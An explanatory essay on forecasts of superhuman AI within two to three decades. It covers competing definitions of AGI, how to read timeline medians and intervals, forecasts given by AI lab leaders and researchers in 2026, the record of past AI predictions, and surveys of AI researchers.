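# Should we expect superhuman AI within two to three decades?

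## What is being claimed, and how strongly?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines for work that people do by thinking, including reading, planning, proving theorems and writing software. For most of the field's history, each system did one job, such as playing chess. The leading systems of 2026, among them OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, take on many kinds of work from a written request, though they still need supervision and make elementary mistakes. Many technically informed people think that systems able to do practically all intellectual work better than any human will probably exist within 20 to 30 years, by about 2046 to 2056. Others think that nobody has grounds for that much confidence.

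Much of this disagreement is real, but some comes from loose wording. Two people who predict "AGI by 2035" may mean different things by "AGI", and someone who says it "could arrive by 2035" may think the chance is 10% or 90%.

### What counts as arrival

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches a capable human across practically all intellectual work. Superhuman AI is a system or set of systems that does practically all of that work better than the best human experts. Superhuman AI would also count as human-level, so it cannot arrive before human-level AI, though the two could arrive close together.

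Transformative AI is defined by its effect on civilisation, such as doubling the pace of science, rather than by its level of skill. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates two claims. The first is that AI will soon produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans. The second is that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Someone can accept the first claim and still doubt the second, because electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

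AGI is the term that causes the most trouble. Even Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, have defined it differently. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg used AGI for a machine that can "do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do". A system could meet that definition and still fall well short of the one Hassabis gave at Davos in January 2026. In remarks transcribed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he required every cognitive capability that humans have, including the rare abilities to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new genre of art. He also required bodily skill.

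Legg has since split the term in two, and his forecast shows how the choice of definition changes a predicted date. As The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Two people who accept that gap and expect minimal AGI in 2028 would expect the same events, but one could predict AGI in 2028 and the other between 2031 and 2034, depending on which definition each uses.

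Some forecasters avoid the word. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses two narrower terms. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is very nearly superhuman AI as defined above. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a longer list of events people may have in mind when they give a date, including the development of a system with some stated capability, its first impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events can be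 years apart.

### Timelines, medians and intervals

In this debate, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which some stated level of AI arrives. The simplest way to write one down is as a rising curve F(t), the probability that this level has arrived by year t. The median is the year when F(t) reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks the AI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. The 80% interval runs from the year when F(t) reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%.

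The median is easy to confuse with the single most likely year, which statisticians call the mode. Readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario in the field, confused the two. The scenario describes month by month how superhuman AI appears in 2027. Seven months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to say that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Superhuman AI can't arrive earlier than tomorrow but could arrive very late, so these distributions usually have a long right-hand tail, which puts the median later than the mode.

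Forecasters who give the same median date for superhuman AI can still disagree about how likely it is to arrive within 20 to 30 years. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give a median of 2040, 14 years from 2026. Anna puts 10% on a wait of less than half that long and 10% on a wait of more than double, so her 80% interval is 2033 to 2054. Ben puts 10% on less than a fifth of the wait and 10% on more than five times as long, so his interval is 2029 to 2096. If both forecasts follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, Anna's probability of arrival is about 75% by 2046 and 92% by 2056, while Ben's is about 61% and 73%.

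### How strong a claim

The claim that superhuman AI will arrive by 2046 or 2056 can be made with at least three strengths. Someone who thinks the chance of arrival by 2056 is too large to ignore, say above 10%, puts the early end of their 80% interval before that year. Someone who thinks arrival by then is more likely than not puts their median before 2056. Someone who is nearly certain, above 90%, puts even the late end of the interval before 2056. The same applies to 2046. From here on, "expect" means "think more likely than not".

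To support a 10% chance of superhuman AI, it is enough to have a plausible route and no known obstacle that would almost surely block it for three decades. A claim above 50% needs positive evidence, such as measured trends that reach superhuman ability in time, a record of success at comparable goals, or informed opinion with some reason to trust it. That evidence has to outweigh all the ways of falling short combined, including obstacles nobody has noticed yet. Near certainty requires evidence against almost every possible cause of delay, such as a missing ingredient in today's methods, a shortage of chips, power or money, a war, or a law. Trends in AI ability can't provide this by themselves, because they aren't evidence about whether governments will sign a treaty restricting AI.

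People in the field have made claims of all three strengths. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expressed near certainty in early 2025, when he predicted AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030" (quoted by Toby Ord in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*). The position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants policymakers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, is harder to place. MIRI says in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that it would not be surprised by superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away, but "surprised" might mean 80% or 95% confidence. MIRI also concedes that no formal method exists for calculating a year, and bases its guess on the size of recent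 improvements and on the money and people now at work. That evidence seems to justify saying "more likely than not", but gives only weak support for anything much stronger.

Denials also vary in strength. Showing that near certainty that superhuman AI is coming lacks support is not an argument against a probability of 60%. Rejecting even the weakest version of the claim requires more than 90% confidence that superhuman AI will not exist by 2056. That is itself a confident forecast about technology thirty years away, and it needs evidence like any other forecast.

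### Possible to build, and built

The claim that superhuman AI will be built by 2046 is stronger than the claim that it could be, because it assumes not only enough knowledge, chips and money but also that somebody chooses to build it and nobody stops them. Headlines and many forecasters blur this difference, but the more careful forecasters now attach a condition. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives 1 chance in 3 of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Zvi's transcription in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) has him saying there is a "reasonable chance" within a year of systems much better than humans at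 almost everything.

A conditional forecast turns into an unconditional one by simple averaging:

P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 60% chance by 2046 if development runs freely and 30% if governments or companies restrain it, and thinks restraint is 40% likely. Their overall probability is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30%, or 48%. They therefore think superhuman AI is more likely than not by 2046 if the claim assumes free development, but not if it allows for the chance of restraint.

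People may choose to slow AI development. Amodei himself has called for slowing the release of the most advanced models, and Christiano made his forecast while arguing for a pause. How much a slowdown would affect a forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. A five-year pause would make a forecast for 2027 wrong but would not rule out most forecasts for 2056. A lasting international ban could make both wrong.

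### Who says what, late in 2026

The dates that follow come mostly from interviews and podcasts. Hassabis gave his to *WSJ Magazine* in October, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Legg repeated his in the *Financial Times* in September, as reported in CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, discussed theirs with Patel (2026) in November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel's own forecast.

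| Who | What arrives | Date or probability | Stated condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | full automation of AI research | "slightly more likely than not in 2027" | no substantial slowdown | Patel |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors | top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year | no slowing down | Patel |
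| Legg | minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | none | CNA |
| Hassabis | AGI | two to three years, so 2028 or 2029 | none | Tom's Guide |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030 | none | The Long Game |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 | none | Patel |

Legg and Hassabis probably don't agree on 2028, though they appear to. Hassabis defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. His example is what he calls the Einstein Test, described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026): train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. That is much closer to Legg's full AGI, which Legg would put in the early 2030s. Hassabis therefore seems to expect the same event a few years earlier than his co-founder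 does.

Hassabis has also shortened his forecast quickly. In January 2026 he put AGI five to ten years away, and by May he was saying about 2030. He has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists pay attention, which is a reason to discount the precise year. His incentives have changed a little too, since he is now Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair and no longer runs the laboratory day to day, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). MIRI, though worried about AI itself, puts little weight on such statements from laboratory heads because laboratories can always hype their product.

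With Kokotajlo the wording matters most. Patel's summary is that he "expects superintelligence next year", meaning 2027. What Kokotajlo said in the conversation is weaker: the full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and after that progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot. The written forecast for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, a range of 35 to 65% across its several authors, also straddles even odds. An article by Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, gave a very different impression in October, but the change it reports dates from January. By August Kokotajlo already gave 50% to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and in November he and his colleagues moved to 2027 after the evaluation group METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. (Voss also gives 2027 as his earlier median,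 when it was his most likely year.)

Erdil has the longest timeline in the table, but his median of 2040 means that he still thinks full automation by 2046 is more likely than not. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI research done by AI will set off an explosive acceleration within about three years. Erdil too has moved his forecast earlier, from a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, the figure that Ord cites.

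The firmest sceptics give no date. Marcus accepts Hassabis's demanding definition and says that AGI will not come this decade and is not even close, which leaves open whether it will come by 2046. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it "completely baseless" to think AI smarter than people likely by 2030. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), quotes her argument that forecasters rely on machines that build smarter machines, yet nobody can specify the operations such machines would have to carry out; anyone who could would have built one already. Häggström replies that this proves too much, which seems right as far as it goes, because if forecasting an invention required a blueprint, nobody could have had grounds to expect any invention before it existed. Hattiangadi's argument still counts somewhat against narrow date ranges,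 since without a blueprint it is hard to know how many steps remain, but it counts much less against a probability spread over thirty years.

### What "long" has come to mean

These positions would have looked strange ten years ago, as Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, an April 2025 essay in her newsletter, *Rising Tide* (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" answered that nothing suggested it would come in the next 30. To show how much argument the short view then required, Toner cites a 2016 post that spends 8,500 words defending the claim that the probability of advanced AI by 2036 is above 10%. By 2025, someone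 who expected human-level AI in the 2030s counted as having long timelines.

The change may be less widespread than it looks to people in technology circles. One reader of Toner replied that timelines had shortened among the people she knows in those circles, but that a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them, and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader allowed that the physicists might not know the latest AI, and added that AI people might not know how hard physics is. A shift in what counts as a long timeline is evidence that a group of people changed their beliefs, not evidence about machines. They may have had good reasons, or they may have influenced one another.

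It does change what someone has to show to defend or attack the claim about 2046 to 2056. That claim was once bold but is now more cautious than every forecast in the table, so an argument against 2027 or 2030 does not by itself refute it. If 2030 passes without superhuman AI, we should lower the probability for the longer window somewhat, because some of the reasons for the early dates also support the later ones. But someone who thinks Kokotajlo's forecast is fifteen years too early still expects superhuman AI in the early 2040s.

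## How have earlier forecasts of human-level AI turned out?

People have predicted human-level AI within a few decades for about as long as the field has existed, and several of the predicted dates passed long ago. Skeptics of the 2026 forecasts can cite that record. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of the original texts to check what the forecasters had claimed. Their record is poor, but slightly better than its reputation.

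### The dates that passed

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* notes that this took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Most people who quote it date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985. In 1980 the whole AI industry was worth a few million dollars. Its showpiece a few years later was an expert system, a program that applied rules taken from human specialists to help the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders.

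Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Even so, the forecast was wrong. Comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth automating, but Simon's famous sentence was about what machines would be able to do, and they couldn't do it.

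Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that he was convinced "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then machines were about to beat the best human players at chess, but they still couldn't do almost any other intellectual work as well as people. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that 2022 was the first year an AI could answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert.

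In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone managed it within a century. That gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an "explosion" in which machines design better machines. By 1970 he had postponed the date by 16 years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

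Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2023 AI could write a decent high-school history essay, but by Alexander's grading it still could not translate as well as a fluent amateur. Vinge predicted only that the means would exist by then, so if someone builds superhuman AI in the 2030s by scaling up the methods of 2023, his defenders could argue that he was right.

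In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. This notorious prediction should probably not be counted, because Minsky denied having said it and the article contained other errors. The reporter, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a Stanford robot called Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

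Not everyone in the field shared the founders' optimism. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was proved wrong in 1992 and the second in 2022, while the third, the largest, has been right so far.

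Some people also explained at the time why the optimists were likely to be wrong. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, told a 1961 panel that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer, one in which no single component does an easily described job. This is a fair description of the artificial neural networks behind today's systems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the methods of the day in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that if he had studied the question at the time for less than 15 hours, mostly with optimists, he might have believed Simon and Minsky, and that with more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon. This is a judgement in hindsight, and he says he can't be confident of it.

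### Dates from computing power

A second group of forecasters estimates how much computation a human brain does, then extrapolates the falling price of computer hardware to find when that much will be affordable. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec put the requirement at 10 trillion operations per second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 2009 he said that a $1,000 computer equal to a brain was still 20 to 30 years away, or between 2029 and 2039, so that forecast can't be checked yet.

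Hardware has roughly kept to Moravec's schedule. Muehlhauser (2016) cites a calculation by the research group AI Impacts that, on Moravec's method, computing power equal to a human brain's already cost only about $3 an hour in 2015. Human-level AI did not arrive with it. Readers still disagree about whether Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2028 or only the hardware for it. Either way, an accurate hardware forecast is little help in predicting when someone will develop the software.

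The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts also rely on the growth of computing, has long predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether it is a machine. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, cite this as an example of a prediction that people can check. It is still open too. Turing expected machines to fool judges about 30% of the time by 2000. Passing the test would fall well short of human-level AI, since a machine can chat convincingly for a short time and still be unable to do most jobs.

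### Is AI always twenty years away?

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to study past forecasts systematically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something near it. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the 50% date if the forecast gave one. If someone had predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he used the year without adjusting it. He had to use his judgement to convert phrases such as "within thirty years".

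The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Many predictions still clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve predictions of dates. They had theoretical grounds for expecting this, because experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on when human-level AI arrives.

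The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misreading of the data. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each forecaster reached the date, where the entry "expert authority" meant roughly an unexplained expert hunch or a layperson's reliance on one. Armstrong had read this entry as "is an expert", so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction.

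Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by who they were, and the groups no longer looked alike.

| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

As Armstrong pointed out, the cluster still appears in this table, but mainly among people who had made human-level AI their career or cause. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports a related bias, with surveys giving medians about a decade later than the dates people volunteer in public. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that surveys are biased too, because people who choose to answer questions about AGI probably already believe that it matters.

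The collection was also narrow. AI Impacts had 65 forecasts after removing some entries. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for forecasts belonged to the same social circles as many of the forecasters they found.

For a long stretch after about 1973, few researchers discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, although the popular saying that AI is always twenty years away implies that they kept promising it. The collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, and two of those are Moravec's. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that the field's founders were unusually optimistic.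 All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years ahead, 30 years being the median for the whole collection, and the probability of this happening by chance is below 2%. Forecasts from before and after 2000 look much alike.

Armstrong and Sotala also read too much into the resemblance between failed predictions and the rest. A forecast could only have failed by 2012 if its date fell before 2012, so the failures had to be fairly short-range. It is not very surprising that many of them predicted AI in around twenty years.

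A weaker version of the saying holds up. Muehlhauser noticed that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year. He suspects that people with no idea when a technology will come say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon without a clear path and more than 50 seems overconfident without a specific obstacle. Alexander found something similar in two surveys of AI researchers, from 2016 and 2022, which asked when AI would reach 32 milestones such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. The median date moved three years later between the surveys. It should have stayed the same if the researchers were judging real difficulty and had learned nothing new, and moved six years later if they were giving a distance that sounded right.

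Since then, some forecasts have moved earlier instead. According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later and in 2033 a year after that. The expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland writes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median in 2018 was 2070. These forecasters plainly don't always predict the same number of years ahead, but dates that move by decades in a few years aren't reliable guides to the year either.

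### Do forecasters expect AI just in time to save them?

A more cynical theory, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive at the end of their own lives, when they would most like to be rescued. It is named partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. She is said to have collected public predictions that people would upload their minds to computers and found that each forecaster's date matched his or her seventieth birthday, but nobody kept the data.

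The theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives fails for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test. If everyone expected AI at the end of their life, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about 50 years and a 70-year-old about 10, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. The theory may still fit mind uploading, which would save a person from death more directly. The result is also some evidence against wishful thinking, but only the kind that depends on age. Enthusiasts aged 25 and 70 could both say "twenty years" because both want AI soon.

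### Forecasts that were too slow

In the 2020s forecasters have more often predicted AI milestones too late than too early. Two surveys that Alexander compared show when this changed. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did well at first. Of the milestones Alexander could score in 2023, they had predicted six too early and six too late, and their median date for the high-school essay was exactly right. The researchers surveyed in 2022 were too late on all nine milestones that AI had reached, and eight of the nine fell outside the range they had given. AI had reached some of them before the survey. The researchers predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program called Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the median forecasts had put four to ten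 years away.

Superforecasters, people with strong measured records in forecasting tournaments, did no better on one famous question. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. People cite this forecast because it missed so badly, so it doesn't show how accurate the superforecasters were overall, but the question was important and they were nearly certain the answer would be no.

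Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the broadest recent comparison of forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which covers 18 months. It includes his own forecasts, some of them from a panel he joined in August 2025, where he was more bullish than most. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. A model's time horizon here is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

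| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | passed in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
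| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public predicted the slowest progress, and AI experts were somewhat more accurate. Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a stake in the result, but he also reports evidence that doesn't help his case. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

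The five misses in the table are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster progress did continue, and anyone who had guessed wrong about that underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once.

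The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as those on the Millennium Prize list, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians have not yet independently verified the proof, and doing so could take several years. In October, OpenAI claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems but warned that those without a machine-checked proof could contain errors.

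If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the researchers' median of 2054 was about 28 years too late. If it fails, the survey question stays open, but 2054 still looks very late if even a good part of the other work is sound. Few forecasters did well. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

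### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters have only recently tended to underestimate AI progress, and some recent forecasts still expected it too soon. The 2016 panel expected AI to match the best human laundry folders by about 2021 and to beat the best human Angry Birds players by 2020, but neither had happened when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

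Todd thinks company leaders are the main group whose predictions have been too optimistic since early 2025, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Some of their predictions are hard to grade. A commenter on jessicata's list, *2025 in ai predictions*, complained about one that seemed to be about Nobel-level discoveries by late 2026 or early 2027. On a closer reading, it covered only AI able to do what a Nobel laureate could do in hours or days, while the discoveries themselves take laureates years.

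*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, had a reputation as about the most aggressive forecast in circulation. According to its authors' own grading, which Todd cites, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace holds, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen between about spring 2028 and early 2029. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. This is a good record for a detailed scenario, but it covers only the early part and barely tests the boldest claim, that AI will take over AI research and speed it up enormously.

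### What this implies for 2046 to 2056

The founders' forecasts were far too early, while recent forecasters have mostly been too late. Part of the difference comes from how forecasts are scored. Until someone builds human-level AI, a forecast of it can be proven wrong only by being too early. The 42% who answered "more than 50 years" in the 1972 survey may turn out to have been decades too late, but nobody can show it yet. A list of failed AGI forecasts will therefore contain only those that were too optimistic, even if most forecasters were not.

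The 2054 date for mathematics has the opposite problem, because by 2026 we could only have learned that it was too late, not that it was too early. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as the FrontierMath score at the end of 2026, can prove too high or too low. They are the fairest part of the recent record, and most forecasters underestimated progress on them too.

The forecasts also differ in scope. Simon and Minsky predicted human-level AI itself, while the forecasts of the 2020s that have come due covered only parts of it and looked a few years ahead at most. Many in the founders' generation assumed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but other human abilities did not follow for decades. Results on FrontierMath could mislead in the same way. The evidence is better today in that a single system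 can do mathematics, programming and essay writing, while Deep Blue could only play chess. But people are still bad at judging which abilities are hard for AI, so we can't be sure that the ones it still lacks are easy. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers on the 2022 panel expected AI to reach their milestones and the order in which it did.

No forecaster has much of a track record at a range of 20 to 30 years. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to learn from old forecasts of ten years or more, but it learned little, partly because the forecasts were too vague to score. "Twenty to thirty years" is also the sort of answer people give when they don't know. It could still be right, but it deserves very little trust apart from the reasons behind it.

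The old failures count more heavily against near certainty than against thinking arrival by 2056 more likely than not. Minsky was "convinced", and he was wrong. Muehlhauser's 70% interval in 2016 ran from 10 to 120 years, and he was confident that human-level AI would not arrive within ten. That has held up, but the interval was so wide that it was not much of a test. The old failures are also a poor reason to add decades to every forecast by habit. Superforecasters were among the most cautious about AI in recent years, and their forecasts were among the furthest off.

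Correcting for past errors matters more when a forecast is longer. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years. Tripling that wait, the worst case in Todd's rule for company leaders, gives 2032 to 2035, still well before 2046. Simon predicted that machines would do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, and more than three times that long has passed without it happening. If a twenty-year forecast of superhuman AI by 2046 is wrong by the same factor, superhuman AI will arrive after 2086.

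## What dates do surveys and forecasting panels give?

Surveys avoid some of the bias in volunteered forecasts because everyone answers the same question, including researchers who would never have announced a date. The main surveys since 2012 give a 50% chance of something like human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2061, and the newest large survey of AI researchers gives 2042. But the same series of surveys includes a second question that should produce the same date or an earlier one, and its date has never been earlier than 2098.

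### Müller and Bostrom's poll

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants at conferences on the philosophy and theory of AI and on AGI, members of a Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a fairly lenient definition of human-level AI, since a machine could meet it and still be worse than experts at everything. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, 31% of those invited replied, and the combined medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

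The 2040 date depends a lot on people who had already committed themselves to AGI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from the AGI conference and only 29 from the list of most cited authors. The response rate was 65% at the AGI conference, 43% at the philosophy conference and 10% in the Greek association, and their median dates were 2040, 2048 and 2050 respectively. The most cited authors would be the most interesting group, but the AI Impacts table lists the same three dates for them as for all four groups combined, which may be a copying error.

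Müller and Bostrom warned in their invitation that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, but more than two-thirds did not respond.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has since surveyed AI researchers four times with various collaborators. It invites everyone who published at leading AI conferences in a given year, rather than audiences with a special interest in AGI. The first survey took place in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2018. It went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

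The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is close to superhuman AI, but it is stricter in that "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing, and looser in that machines are compared with workers in general rather than with the best experts. Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption, so their dates leave out much of the risk of a war or a ban. AI Impacts averages the respondents' probability curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

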